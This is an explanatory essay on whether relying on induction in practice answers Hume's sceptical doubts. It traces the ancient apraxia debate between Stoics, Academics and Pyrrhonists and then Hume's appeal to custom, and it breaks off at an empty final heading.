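# Does acting on causal and inductive beliefs refute Hume's doubts about them?

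## Hume's doubts and the objection from practice

David Hume (1711–1776) was a Scottish philosopher who asked what supports our beliefs about things we have not observed. For example, people expect the next loaf of bread to feed them because earlier loaves did. Philosophers call this kind of inference, from observed cases to unobserved ones, induction. Hume argued that no reasoning supports it, and he raised a related doubt about the belief that objects outside the mind cause what we perceive. He first published the core of his argument about induction in a few short paragraphs of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), then explained it much more fully and clearly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Philosophers call the difficulty of answering him the problem of induction. Bertrand Russell thought that if nobody could solve it, there would be "no intellectual difference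 between sanity and insanity".

This report uses "the objection from practice" for the claim that our reliance on causal and inductive beliefs when we act answers sceptical doubts about them. The objection appeals to Hume's behaviour rather than challenging his reasoning. He ate bread and kept his hand out of the fire, so, on this view, he can hardly have doubted that bread feeds and fire burns. The objection is older than Hume, since the ancient sceptics had to answer the charge that someone who assents to nothing cannot act. Hume anticipated it and attributed it to an opponent: "My practice, you say, refutes my doubts." He thought the opponent had missed the point. Whether he was right depends on what his doubts were and which of several different claims the opponent is making.

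### The argument about bread

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume divides the objects of human inquiry into two kinds. We can establish relations of ideas, such as the truths of arithmetic, by thinking alone. Matters of fact depend on how the world is, and we can deny any of them without contradiction. For example, it is as intelligible to say that the sun will not rise tomorrow as to say that it will. We perceive or remember some matters of fact, but Hume holds that we rely on cause and effect for the rest. A man who believes that his friend is in France will cite a letter as his reason, and someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people were once there.

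We learn what causes what only from experience. Adam, with perfect reason but no experience, could not have told from the transparency of water that it would suffocate him. The same is true of familiar cases, such as one billiard ball setting another moving, though we imagine that we could have predicted these without experience. The motion of the second ball is a separate event from the motion of the first, and before any experience many other outcomes are just as conceivable.

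Hume uses the example of bread to ask what supports the conclusions we draw from experience. We can see and feel bread's colour, weight and consistency, but not whatever in it nourishes the human body, which Hume calls its secret powers. Past loaves with this appearance nourished us, and we expect the next one to do the same. Hume insists that the claim about past loaves and the claim about the next one are two different propositions, and he asks what takes a reasoner from the first to the second.

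The connection is not intuitive, which in Hume's vocabulary means self-evident, so if reasoning makes the link, it needs a further premise. The obvious candidate is what later writers call the uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones and the future will resemble the past. No one can demonstrate this principle as a geometer demonstrates a theorem, because a demonstration proves something whose denial is a contradiction, and there is no contradiction in nature changing its course. We can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, yet tastes of salt or burns like fire. That leaves arguments from experience, but every such argument already relies on the assumption that the future will conform to the past, so using one to prove that assumption would be "evidently going in a circle". Nor does it help that nature has been uniform so far, because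 the inference from past uniformity to future uniformity is what needs support.

Hume supports this with observations about how people infer. A single experience gives us little confidence, while a hundred uniform ones give us a great deal, even though the hundredth is just like the first. He cannot find a process of reasoning that would draw a conclusion from a hundred such cases but not from one. He also observes that a child who has burnt a finger on a candle avoids candles afterwards. If there is an argument for this inference so subtle that philosophers have trouble producing it, the child surely did not use it. Hume thinks the child acts from custom, the mind's habit of passing from one event to the event that usually accompanies it.

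The implications for justification are less clear. In the numbered reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Induction*, the argument needs an extra premise to get from "no chain of reasoning supports this inference" to "this inference is not justified". Don Garrett and David Owen deny that Hume held this premise. They read him as doing psychology and asking which mental process produces the belief. *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction* (Millican 2012) takes a middle position that fits the text better than either extreme. On this reading, Hume does deny that induction has any independent rational warrant, but he still endorses it because he rejects the assumption that we may rely only on methods with such a warrant. Hume writes that only a "fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, so an objector who argues that he ought to go on eating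 bread is arguing for something he already granted.

### Perceptions and their causes

The last section of the *Enquiry*, *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, contains a companion argument about external objects. Hume writes that people instinctively take what they see for the object itself, such as a hard, white table that stays in the room when they leave it. He argues that a little reflection undermines this belief. The table we see gets smaller as we walk away, but the real table does not, so what our mind perceived was an image of the table.

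Whether our perceptions are copies of external objects that cause them is a question of fact, and only experience can settle questions of fact about causes. But the mind has only perceptions, so nobody has observed an object alongside the perception it is supposed to produce, in the way that we have observed bread and then nourishment. The mind's own energy or some unknown spirit might produce our perceptions, and in dreams and madness we do have perceptions that no external thing causes. Appealing to God's truthfulness does not help, because it would imply that our senses never deceive us, and because a person who doubts the external world has given up the evidence from which he might have argued that God exists.

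Hume's argument about objects is more damaging than his argument about bread. We have often observed both the bread's appearance and the nourishment that follows, and the doubt is only about the next case. But we have never observed an object itself, only its image, and Hume thinks our instinctive belief that the image is the object is plainly false. Millican (2025), in *Hume, Naturalism and Scepticism*, emphasizes this contrast when he discusses the harsher version of the argument in the *Treatise*. It may be reasonable to keep a default belief in uniformity when nothing counts against it, but it is much harder to be satisfied with a belief that one knows to be confused.

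This is awkward for anyone who wants to argue from practice. People act on the instinctive belief about tables all day long, and they manage very well. If Hume is right that the belief is false, then constant and successful reliance on a belief does not guarantee its truth. (A reader who thinks that we see tables, and not images of tables, will of course refuse the example.)

### Doubting one loaf and doubting everything

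Just before he mentions his own practice, Hume says that the hidden nature of things, and therefore their effects, sometimes changes while their appearance stays the same. He then asks, "Why may it not happen always, and with regard to all objects?"

Local and global doubts call for different treatment. A local doubt concerns one inference and rests on a specific reason to think that this case may differ. For example, someone who hears that flour from a certain mill has made the neighbours ill may doubt that the loaf on the table is safe to eat. A global doubt concerns all inductive inference at once, with no special reason to distrust any one case. Hume moves from one to the other in a single sentence. If he were inferring the global doubt from the local one, his argument would be "some things have changed, so everything may change", which is itself an argument from experience and so open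 to the global doubt. Read charitably, he is asking what rules out the possibility that everything may change.

Local doubt changes what people do. They buy a different loaf or ask where the miller got his grain, and what they learn may settle the doubt. Global doubt gives no reason to do one thing rather than another. If bread and gravel are equally uncertain as food, the uncertainty is no reason to prefer either, and testing the bread will not help, because the test is only one more past case. So a person's general reliance on induction settles very little about any particular inference. Competent people constantly rely on experience while distrusting particular inferences. Hume's own example is eggs, which look as alike as anything can, though nobody expects them all to taste the same.

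Several recent philosophers, including Elliott Sober, John Norton and Samir Okasha, suspect that inductive inferences share no single uniformity principle that the global doubt could call into question. The future resembles the past only in some respects. A woman who has been under forty on every birthday so far should not expect to be under forty on all the rest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this view, each inductive inference rests on its own empirical presupposition, which other evidence may support, but that evidence rests on further presuppositions. The result is a regress instead of Hume's circle. Philosophers disagree about whether the regress is any less sceptical than the circle, but this view makes the local question of what an inference assumes, and what supports that assumption, more pressing than it looks in Hume.

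### The agent and the philosopher

Hume's immediate answer is that his opponent has mistaken the question. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he writes, but as a philosopher with "some share of curiosity" he wants to know what the inference is based on. He had set up this distinction in the opening pages of the book, where he contrasts philosophers who consider man "chiefly as born for action" with those who consider him as a reasonable being and examine his understanding.

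The same person can ask, as an agent, whether to eat a piece of bread and, as a philosopher, what argument leads from past loaves to a conclusion about this one. Eating the bread settles the first question but doesn't supply the missing premise in that argument, which is what Hume asked for. He gives his full reply at the end of the *Enquiry*, where he recommends a modest, "mitigated" scepticism.

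This distinction fits fairly well with the one philosophers now draw between epistemic and practical reasons. An epistemic reason bears on whether a belief is true, while a practical reason bears on whether holding the belief, or acting on it, serves our ends. If experience counts for anything, the baker's long record of sound loaves is an epistemic reason to believe that today's loaf is sound, and hunger is a practical reason to eat it. You can have one kind of reason without the other. If someone offers you a fortune for believing that the number of stars is even, you have an excellent practical reason for the belief but no epistemic reason.

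Hume does not use these terms, and some interpreters doubt that he distinguished the two kinds of reason. *Hume's practically epistemic conclusions?* describes an increasingly popular reading of the *Treatise* on which beliefs are justified by being useful and agreeable to ourselves and others. If that reading is correct, Hume himself held something close to one form of the objection from practice.

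### Five claims under one name

People who appeal to practice against Hume may be making any of five claims. These claims support different conclusions, and none of them alone shows that our causal and inductive beliefs are true or that we have epistemic reason to hold them.

The crudest version of the objection accuses the sceptic of insincerity. He professes to doubt that bread will nourish him, yet he eats it, so he must believe that it will. This would count against someone who claimed to lack the belief, but Hume made no such claim and says that we foresee the nourishment "with certainty". It is also not obvious that eating shows belief in the full sense. Baxter (2016), in *A Pyrrhonian Interpretation of Hume on Assent*, distinguishes actively endorsing something because one appreciates the reasons for it from passively acquiescing in how things appear, a distinction he borrows from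 the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. A person might eat bread on acquiescence alone. Even if eating does reveal a belief, the objector still needs the premise that the beliefs people reveal in action tend to be true. The natural evidence for that premise is the track record of such beliefs, and using that record as evidence relies on induction.

Objectors also claim that nobody can live by the doubts. Hume himself says that we could not subsist without continually reasoning about matters of fact, and that excessive sceptical principles "vanish like smoke" when they leave the schools and meet the business of life. If so, lasting doubt is psychologically impossible. Peter Strawson thought this was enough, and that we may neglect doubts which are powerless against our natural disposition to believe. Millican calls the general position justificatory naturalism (the naturalness of a belief somehow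 justifies it or lets us keep it) and denies that it was Hume's. Perhaps nobody may blame me for a belief I cannot help having, but my being unable to help it is not evidence that the belief is true. Hume says that custom, "like other instincts, may be fallacious and deceitful". The objector would have to show that the beliefs human nature forces on us are all, or mostly, true.

Another objection is that the doubts are harmful. It is often made alongside the previous claim, although a doubt that nobody can sustain will not do much lasting damage. Hume makes both points in one paragraph. He writes that "all human life must perish" if the principles of the Pyrrhonists, the ancient sceptics who suspended judgement on every question, were to prevail steadily, but that we need not worry, since nature is too strong for them. Millican argues that the remark about nature is an aside and that the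 argument rests on the harm, so it would keep its force even if people could live as sceptics. The harm gives us a practical reason to avoid the doubt. It would give us an epistemic reason only if a belief's being good for us were linked to its being true, and ruinous truths and comfortable falsehoods are both common. The prediction that thoroughgoing doubters would starve is also itself an induction. Millican concedes that Hume cannot prove it to a Pyrrhonist who consistently abstains from induction, but thinks that he does not have to, since Hume never undertook to accept only what he could prove.

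A more philosophical objector will say that acting presupposes the uniformity of nature, whatever the sceptic feels. Someone who eats bread to be fed treats eating as a means to that end, and nothing can serve as a means unless it will do now the kind of thing it has done before. So the sceptic who acts for a purpose commits himself to the uniformity principle, or to as much of it as his action requires, and cannot consistently deny it while he acts. Even if that is so, people can presuppose things that are false, as when I lay a place for a guest who has missed her train. Some philosophers defend relying on such presuppositions by appealing to entitlement, a right to rely on a presupposition without having evidence for it, and Crispin Wright has argued that we have such a right to the uniformity principle. An entitlement would make the reliance rational, but it would not be evidence that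 nature is uniform. Wesley Salmon complained that accepting postulates which nobody can justify turns scientific method into "a matter of faith".

The last and weakest claim is that induction is the best bet, whether or not it will succeed. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the classic version of this claim in 1938, considered Hume's argument unassailable. He compared us to a patient whose physician does not know whether an operation will save him, but does know that if anything can, an operation will. Philosophers call this type of argument a vindication. It aims to show that a method is the best available means to an end, without showing that the method will succeed. A sound vindication would give everyone who wants to predict the future a practical reason to use induction, just as the patient has a reason to consent to surgery. But the patient so far has no reason to expect that he will recover.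 Laurence BonJour holds that an inductive conclusion is justified, in the sense that matters here, only if there is reason to think it likely to be true, and Reichenbach agreed with Hume that we have no such reason.

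## The ancient charge that a sceptic cannot act

Hume granted that he expected bread to feed him, so eating it conflicted little with his doubts. Acting was a bigger problem for the ancient sceptics, because many of them professed to suspend judgement about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* describes "a life without belief" as their most controversial ambition. Their opponents replied that a person who assents to nothing cannot act. This is known as the inactivity charge (*apraxia* in Greek), and Hume later used a form of it against the Pyrrhonists.

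Most of the early argument was between two schools in Athens. The Stoics thought people could have certain knowledge and that a wise person would act on it. The Academic sceptics, who ran Plato's school from the third century BC, argued that nobody had yet shown them any such knowledge.

### The Stoic account of action

The Stoics began with impressions, the ways things strike us. As Vogt explains in *Scepticism and Action* (2010), some impressions are practical, meaning they present an action as the thing to do. We can assent to an impression, which is to hold it true, or not assent. When someone assents to a practical impression, she has an impulse to act, and she acts unless something outside her prevents it. For example, a hungry woman sees a loaf and has the impression that it would be appropriate for her to eat it, and if she assents, she eats it.

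The Stoics thought that other animals go straight from impression to impulse. Pineda-Pérez (2018), in *Las respuestas académicas a la objeción de apraxia*, gives the example of a lion that sees its prey. The lion has an impression that hunting this animal suits its nature, and the impulse to hunt follows at once. The Stoics held that only rational beings can examine an impression before accepting it, and that this makes human actions voluntary and humans responsible for them.

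The inactivity charge follows from this account:

1. A sceptic who lives by his scepticism assents to no impression.
2. A human being has an impulse to act only if he assents to a practical impression.
3. Nobody acts without an impulse.
4. So a sceptic who lived by his scepticism would never act.
5. Sceptics do act.
6. So no sceptic lives by his scepticism.

The argument is valid, and nobody in the debate seriously disputed that sceptics act or that action needs an impulse. The sceptics therefore had to either deny that impulse needs assent or say that the assent it needs is not the kind they withhold.

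In one milder version of the charge, the opponent concedes that the sceptic would move about but denies that he could act rationally, because he would have no standard for choosing one course over another. The Stoics' standard was the cognitive impression, an impression so clear and faithful to its object that it could not be false. The Academics argued that no impression was like this, since a false one can always look just like a true one, as when someone mistakes one egg or twin for another. In Cicero's *Academica* (1933 translation), a dialogue about this dispute, Lucullus speaks for the Stoic side and asks how a harp player could complete a piece, or how anyone could tell a craftsman from an ignoramus, if nobody had a firm grasp of anything.

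Cicero's Lucullus also argues that the sceptic could not live a good life. He says that a good man will suffer torture rather than break a promise, and that no one would accept such a burden without being certain it was his duty. Living well is a separate demand from acting rationally, since a competent swindler chooses his means rationally but does not live well.

### Arcesilaus on impulse and the reasonable

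Arcesilaus, who led the Academy until his death around 241 BC, wrote no philosophical works. Scholars usually credit him with the reply to this charge in Plutarch's *Adversus Coloten*, a defence of several philosophers against Colotes, a follower of Epicurus. According to the reply, the soul has three movements: impression, impulse and assent. We cannot help having impressions. To act, a person needs an impression of something suited to his nature and an impulse towards it, and he can have both while suspending judgement. Assent adds only the possibility of holding a false opinion.

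Colotes' side asked why a man who suspends judgement goes to the bath and not to the mountain, and leaves by the door instead of walking into the wall. Plutarch answered that the bath still appears to the man to be a bath and the door to be a door, because suspending judgement does not disturb his senses.

Arcesilaus denies that human impulse needs assent. The Stoics themselves held that animals act without it, and if a lion can hunt that way, it is not obvious why a person could not eat dinner that way. Pineda-Pérez cites a report that Chrysippus and Antipater, two heads of the Stoic school, dismissed as fiction the idea that a fitting impression produces an impulse without our yielding or assenting to it. Lucullus complained that if we never assent, nothing is in our power, and then there is no room for virtue. Arcesilaus' reply answers the charge that the sceptic would stand still. But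 behaviour that follows automatically from impressions looks like something that happens to a person, and it is hard to see how anyone could deserve praise or blame for it.

He had another reply for those who doubted that a sceptic could act rationally or live well, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* quotes from Sextus Empiricus. On this view, someone who suspends judgement about everything will guide his choices by "the reasonable" (*eulogon*). Happiness comes through wisdom, and wisdom consists in right actions. An action is right if it has a reasonable justification once it has been done, so whoever attends to the reasonable will act rightly and be happy.

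Arcesilaus denies that acting well requires knowledge. Pineda-Pérez illustrates this with a Stoic example of a reasonable impression, "I shall be alive tomorrow". A healthy person with a safe occupation has better reasons to accept this than to reject it, although he could still die in an accident.

Arcesilaus may not have believed any of this himself. The Stoics already defined an appropriate action as one with a reasonable justification, so he may only have been showing them that their ethics did not require knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005) raises a difficulty for the view that he did believe it. For the Stoics, a justification is reasonable if it fits what a wise person knows about good and bad, so a sceptic who adopts their standard seems to accept that such knowledge is possible.

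### Carneades and the coil of rope

Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BC, gave a more detailed account of how to choose without certainty. His standard was the persuasive impression (*pithanon*, which translators of Cicero render as "probable"). A persuasive impression appears true to the person who has it, though nothing guarantees that it is true. Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, sets out his three grades:

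- A persuasive impression appears true, and strikingly so if the conditions are good.
- An undiverted impression is persuasive and conflicts with none of the person's other impressions.
- A tested impression has also survived a deliberate check of such things as the light, the distance and the observer's eyesight.

(Sextus reverses the last two grades in another work. Obdrzalek prefers this order because an impression may happen to fit with all the others without any effort on our part, whereas testing takes work.)

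In Carneades' example, a man enters an unlit room, sees a coil on the floor, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. He has had no time to check, but the impression is persuasive enough to act on when he might otherwise be bitten. When he comes back, he notices that the coil has not moved, and it now seems to him that it is not a snake. But he knows that snakes keep still when they are numb with cold, so he prods the coil with a stick. It still does not move, and he accepts that it is not a snake.

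Even a tested impression can be false, since a snake that is cold enough might not react when prodded with a stick. Carneades advised matching the amount of testing to the importance of the question and the time available, so a trivial matter needs only a persuasive impression, while a grave one calls for the whole procedure.

Cicero answers the claim that a sceptic has no rational way to choose. He describes a man about to sail four miles to Puteoli with a good helmsman, a reliable crew and calm weather. The man does not know that he will arrive, but it seems probable, so he goes. Cicero argues that the Stoics do the same, since they go on voyages, sow crops, marry and have children with nothing better than probability to guide them.

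Carneades still had to explain how a man who accepts that the coil is not a snake can be withholding assent. Cicero reports an answer from Carneades' pupil Clitomachus, who distinguished two senses of withholding assent. In the first, a person never gives absolute assent to any impression, and the wise man does withhold assent in this sense. In the second, a person refuses to say yes or no to anything. The wise man does not do this, since he answers and acts according to what seems probable. On this view, a person needs some kind of approval to act, but not the absolute assent that the Academics gave up.

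Lucullus thought this was cheating, because if nobody can tell true impressions from false ones, nobody can tell which impressions resemble the truth either. He compared the Academics to someone who blinds a man and then tells him that the things he could see are still there. Cicero replied that the Academics had not denied that some impressions are true, only that true ones carry an infallible mark. That seems a fair answer as far as it goes, since a doctor can do better than guess without an infallible sign of disease.

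But we know only from her record that the doctor does better, and Carneades relied on records too. He held that persuasive impressions are true for the most part, and the man in his example knows about cold snakes from snakes that he or other people have come across. Neither Carneades nor his opponents raised Hume's question, which was why past snakes should be any evidence about the thing on this floor.

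### Sextus on following appearances

Sextus, who lived in the second or third century AD and is the main surviving source for Pyrrhonism, did not want to rank impressions as more or less likely to be true. In *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*, Grgić (2016) quotes Sextus's version of the charge. The sceptics' opponents argued that life consists of choosing and avoiding, so a person who does neither stays fixed "like some vegetable". They also argued that a sceptic ordered by a tyrant to do something unspeakable would have to obey or die, and that either choice would show a preference and so betray his scepticism.

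Sextus replied that a Pyrrhonist follows appearances in four ways. Nature makes us able to perceive and think. Feelings compel us, so that hunger takes us to food and thirst to drink. Laws and customs lead us to treat piety as good. And people teach us skills, which we then practise. Under the tyrant, the sceptic will perhaps choose according to the laws and customs he grew up with. Sextus even claims that the sceptic will bear the situation more easily than other people, because he does not also hold the opinion that what is happening to him is bad by nature.

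Sextus denies that choosing something requires believing it is really good. His denial is plausible for a thirsty man with a cup of water, but less so when appearances conflict. Grgić imagines a hungry Pyrrhonist with a sandwich in front of her on a day when the law forbids her to eat it. Feeling and custom conflict, and the four heads include no rule for choosing between them. Grgić concludes that the list only describes human life and was never meant as a decision procedure. If Grgić is right, Sextus can explain how she is able to act but cannot advise her on what to do.

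### Does acting on an appearance amount to believing it?

The modern debate about whether the sceptics held many beliefs and only avoided the word owes a great deal to Myles Burnyeat, who asked "Can the Sceptic Live His Scepticism?" (1980) and answered that he cannot. On Burnyeat's reading, Sextus meant to give up all belief, meaning all acceptance of anything as true. That may seem possible with honey, since a person can report that it tastes sweet to him and leave open whether it is sweet. But the sceptic also says that the arguments on both sides of a question appear equally strong to him. He has no sensation to report in that case, and Burnyeat could not see how the arguments' appearing equally strong to him differed from his believing that they were.

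Michael Frede thought that Sextus never meant to give up so much. In a passage that Grgić quotes, Frede imagines asking a man who has just come indoors whether it is still raining. If he says yes without hesitation, we take him to believe it. A sceptic would answer in the same way and mean what anyone else means. But he has no view, based on some insight into the nature of things, that it is *really* raining. On Frede's reading, the sceptic suspends only theoretical beliefs of that kind and keeps the everyday ones he needs to live.

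Grgić rejects both descriptions. He argues that "belief" is a term from philosophical theories of action, and that a Pyrrhonist has no more reason to accept those theories than any others. She eats because she is hungry, and she can leave it to philosophers to decide whether that involves a belief. This position is consistent, but it leaves open whether she has one, which the rest of us may still want to know.

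On a dispositional account, believing something requires certain tendencies but no special inner act. In the simplest version, which Alexander Bain came close to in the nineteenth century, to believe that something is so is to be ready to act as if it were. The inactivity charge would then be true almost by definition, since anyone who acts for a purpose would have beliefs. Arcesilaus could not answer the charge by comparing himself to a lion, because the lion would have beliefs too.

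The simplest version is too simple, though, and the man in the dark room shows why. Suppose that jumping costs him one unit of trouble, while a bite that jumping would prevent costs a thousand. It is then worth his while to jump if the chance of a snake is anything above one in a thousand. He may jump while feeling almost sure that the thing is a rope. What people do depends on what they stand to lose as well as on what they think, so readiness to act as if something were true is not enough for believing it. (Karl Popper later held that we can act on well-tested theories without any inductive belief in them.)

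Better dispositional accounts of belief include what a person would say, what would surprise him and what conclusions he would draw, as well as how he acts. At the table, Sextus' Pyrrhonist would reach for the bread, say that there is bread if someone asked, and be startled to bite into plaster. But if a philosopher asked whether it is bread in its real nature, he would give arguments on both sides and decline to decide. On these accounts, he believes that there is bread on the table in much the way his neighbours do. Burnyeat would then be right that the sceptic does not live without belief, and Frede would be right that he has ordinary beliefs. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether Sextus claimed to have given up such beliefs.

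Carneades' man, who uses a stick to check for a live snake, is harder to explain as someone acting without belief. Frede read Carneades as requiring only that we go along with whichever impression moves us, and thought that we sometimes look more closely before acting simply because that is how we behave. Obdrzalek objects that the tests would then have no point. If checking does not make an impression more likely to be true, she asks, why check the quality of the air and not "dance a jig instead"? The man uses a stick because he thinks a live snake would probably react to it. On her reading, to approve an impression is to take it as probably true, although she admits that this may commit Carneades to the unsceptical view that we occasionally have infallible access to the truth.

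Her objection is convincing about deliberate inquiry. A cat that bats at a strange object may have no reason for doing so, but a person who chooses one test over another because of what it would reveal already treats some things as likely and others as unlikely, which is a modest sort of belief. So people can do a good deal on appearances alone, but they probably cannot investigate anything without believing something.

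### What the charge would show about truth

If the Stoics were right that nobody can act without assenting to something, nobody could follow the sceptic's advice to suspend all judgement. That would be a serious objection to Sextus, as Burnyeat reads him. But the conclusion of the numbered argument is about sceptics, and the argument doesn't show whether the things people assent to are true. On the Stoic account, the man in the dark room could not have jumped without assenting to the impression that there was a snake in front of him, even though that impression was false.

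Cicero made a similar point about memory. Lucullus had argued that memory would be impossible if we had no firm grasp of anything, since nobody can remember what is false. Cicero replied that Siro, an Epicurean, remembered all the doctrines of Epicurus. If people could remember only truths, all those doctrines would be true, which Lucullus' side did not want to admit.

One version of the charge would establish some truths if it succeeded. Lucullus claims that rational action requires cognitive impressions, which cannot be false. If he is right, and people sometimes act rationally, then some of their impressions are true. But the requirement is weak, because the man sailing to Puteoli seems rational and has no such guarantee that he will arrive. Even if Lucullus could show that we need certainty about the boat and the weather in front of us, that certainty would not extend to what happens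 next. The Stoics themselves classed "I shall be alive tomorrow" as merely reasonable, and Hume's doubt about the next loaf concerns the same kind of prediction.

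## Hume's answer to the objection

Hume agreed with the ancient critics of scepticism that a person who expected nothing could not act, but he disagreed with the Stoics about where expectations come from. The Stoics thought that a rational being examines an impression before accepting it. Hume thought that anyone who has often eaten bread will expect the next loaf to nourish him, whether or not he has examined anything, and will still expect it after learning that he has no argument for it. Most of Hume's reply to the objection from practice depends on this psychological claim.

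### Custom in place of argument

In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the fifth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume considers whether people will reason less confidently from experience once they learn that no argument supports the step from past cases to new ones. He sees no danger of this. If argument does not lead the mind to take that step, he says, "some other principle of equal weight and authority" must do so, and that principle will keep its influence as long as human nature stays the same.

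To find this principle, Hume imagines a person with excellent powers of reason who arrives suddenly in the world. The newcomer sees one event follow another but can infer nothing from it, since two events may occur together once by accident. After seeing flame and heat together many times, he expects heat when he sees a flame. He still does not know how flame produces heat, and he has not discovered an argument for expecting it. Even if someone convinced him that reasoning played no part in his expectation, he would still expect heat.

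Hume concludes that the principle behind these inferences is custom, because reason would not need repetition. Reason can draw the same conclusions from one circle as from all the circles in the universe. Hume does not claim to know why repetition affects us this way, and he thinks we may have to accept this effect as a basic fact about the mind.

He also holds that we cannot believe things at will. We can imagine a man's head on a horse's body, but we cannot make ourselves believe that such an animal exists. Hume says a belief feels firmer and steadier than something we merely imagine, and has more influence on what we do. Custom gives this firmness to the thought of whatever usually comes next. When he throws dry wood on a fire, he immediately thinks of the flame growing, not going out. Given the right experience, he says, such a belief is as unavoidable as love for someone who treats us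 well, and no reasoning can produce or prevent it.

That last claim still allows her expectations to change. If she hears that a certain mill's flour has made the neighbours ill, she will stop expecting the loaf to be wholesome. On Hume's account, this is because the news adds to her experience, and custom then leads her to a different expectation. Hume claims only that she will not stop expecting things altogether because a philosopher has shown her that an argument is missing.

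The objector assumes that a person who really found no argument for a belief would give it up, or at least waver. If so, Hume's eating without hesitation would show that he had an argument after all, or that he was only pretending to doubt. But Hume's theory predicts that he will eat without hesitation, because it holds that custom, rather than argument, produces the beliefs he acts on. Without custom, he says, we could never fit means to ends, and there would be "an end at once of all action". His eating is therefore some evidence that custom works on him as it does on everyone else, but not that he has found the missing premise.

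### Subverting a doubt and refuting it

In the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume divides the sceptic's objections to reasoning about matters of fact into popular and philosophical ones. The popular objections are that human understanding is weak, that different ages and nations have held contradictory opinions, and that our judgement varies with sickness and health, youth and old age. Hume thinks these are feeble, for a reason close to the objection from practice. He argues that we reason about matters of fact at every moment and could not survive otherwise, so objections drawn from common life cannot destroy our trust in such reasoning.

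He does not treat the philosophical objections in this way. They include his own argument that nothing but custom leads us from past conjunctions to future ones, and he says that the sceptic "justly insists" on it. Action and employment are the great "subverter" of such doubts, but in the schools the doubts are difficult, "if not impossible", to refute. To refute an argument, someone has to find a false premise or a bad step. Subverting it only requires that people stop being moved by it, and hunger can manage that. (A student who falls asleep over a proof has not found a mistake in it.)

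Hume treats the belief in external objects, or "body", similarly in the *Treatise*. *Hume on External Existence* (Dimech 2018) discusses a passage where he says that we may ask what causes us to believe in body, but that it is "in vain" to ask whether there is any, because we must take this for granted in all our reasoning. Yet he then criticises the ordinary belief much as he does in the *Enquiry*. As Dimech reads him, even the philosophers who replace it with a theory of perceptions that represent objects cannot keep believing their theory in ordinary life. The only remedy Hume offers in that part of the *Treatise* is "Carelessness and in-attention".

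So in the case of body, we return in practice to a belief that Hume thinks he has shown to be false. If returning to common life refuted a philosophical argument, it would refute his argument about the table as well as his argument about bread. Because it would work equally well against good and bad arguments, it is a poor way to refute one.

### Dinner and backgammon

In *Conclusion of this book*, the section that ends the first book of the *Treatise*, Hume describes what happened when he took his doubts to heart. The worst of them came from an argument about checking our own judgements. Any judgement may be mistaken, so a careful person considers how reliable he is and adjusts his confidence. But that assessment may also be mistaken, and so may the assessment of it. Hume thought each check reduced our confidence a little, so if we followed reason all the way, we would end up believing nothing.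 In his view, we keep our beliefs only because the mind cannot follow long and subtle chains of thought with much conviction.

This leaves him with a dilemma. If we make it a rule to ignore all subtle reasoning, we lose science and philosophy, and we also break the rule in adopting it, because the argument for it is subtle reasoning too. If we reject the rule, subtle reasoning destroys every belief we have. Hume says we can choose only between "a false reason and none at all". He does not know what ought to be done, and can only report that people seldom think of the difficulty and quickly forget it when they do.

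For a time Hume is ready to reject all belief and to regard no opinion as more probable than another. Nature gets him out of this state, which reason cannot do. He dines, plays backgammon and talks with his friends, and when he returns to his speculations after three or four hours, they seem "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous".

Hume reports only a change in how the arguments strike him after dinner and backgammon. He does not claim to have found anything wrong with them, so he is not conceding, as an objector might think, that practice has refuted the doubts. He also returns to philosophy. At first he feels like burning his books, but later, when he is tired of company and alone in his room or walking by a river, he becomes curious again about morals, government and the grounds on which he calls one thing true and another false. He also admits that he wants to make a name for himself. If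 his return to ordinary life counted against the doubts, his return to philosophy would have to count in their favour, but both seem to be evidence only of his moods. He concludes that a true sceptic will be "diffident of his philosophical doubts, as well as of his ...".

In the middle of this account, Hume makes the odd remark that he must yield to the current of nature and submit to his senses and understanding, and that in this "blind submission" he shows his sceptical principles most perfectly. Boehm, in *Experimental Philosophy, Blind Submission, and Hume's Other Sceptical Principles*, points out that Hume's language changes. Hume first finds himself "determin'd" to live like other people, much as a leaf on a river has to go downstream, and then says that he "may" and "must" yield. A leaf does not yield to the river, and it would be strange to say that a snail submits to its faculties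 without justification. Boehm argues that only a philosopher can submit blindly in Hume's sense, because only a philosopher has raised the question of justification.

If Boehm is right, two people may eat bread with the same confidence, though one has never thought about induction and the other has looked for an argument for it and found none. Only the second is acting as a sceptic. The objector cannot tell them apart by watching them eat, so eating is a poor test of whether someone shares Hume's doubts.

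### The door or the window

Hume has a character propose such a test in the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, after his death. Cleanthes, who believes that the order in nature is evidence of a designer, tells the sceptic Philo that the company will learn how sincere his scepticism is when the party breaks up. They will see whether he leaves by the door or the window, and whether he really doubts that his body has weight and that a fall could injure it. Colotes' side made much the same joke about Arcesilaus and the wall.

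Philo grants most of what Cleanthes asks for. Cottrell (2024), in *Natural Teleology in Hume’s “Sceptical Solution”*, quotes his reply that a sceptic must act, live and converse like other people, and need give no reason for it except "the absolute necessity he lies under of so doing". Cottrell points out that Philo also says "a kind of instinct or necessity" guides our ordinary reasoning, so the necessity covers beliefs as well as actions. Philo will use the door because he cannot help believing that the window is dangerous.

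So when Philo leaves by the door, Cleanthes learns only what Philo has already told him. The choice is also not a very sensitive test of belief, because a guest who thought a fall from the window only slightly likely to hurt him would still choose the door, since using it has no disadvantage.

Whether necessity is a defence at all is a separate question. Cottrell describes two defences that Philo might have in mind. An excuse concedes that a belief falls short of some standard but clears the believer of blame, whereas an exemption means that the demand for justification does not apply to the believer. Yuval Avnur thinks Hume offers an excuse, and reads Peter Strawson as offering an exemption. The exemption is more ambitious, because someone who is exempt has not failed at anything. But neither defence is a reason to think that the next person who steps out of the window will fall.

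### What survives the doubts

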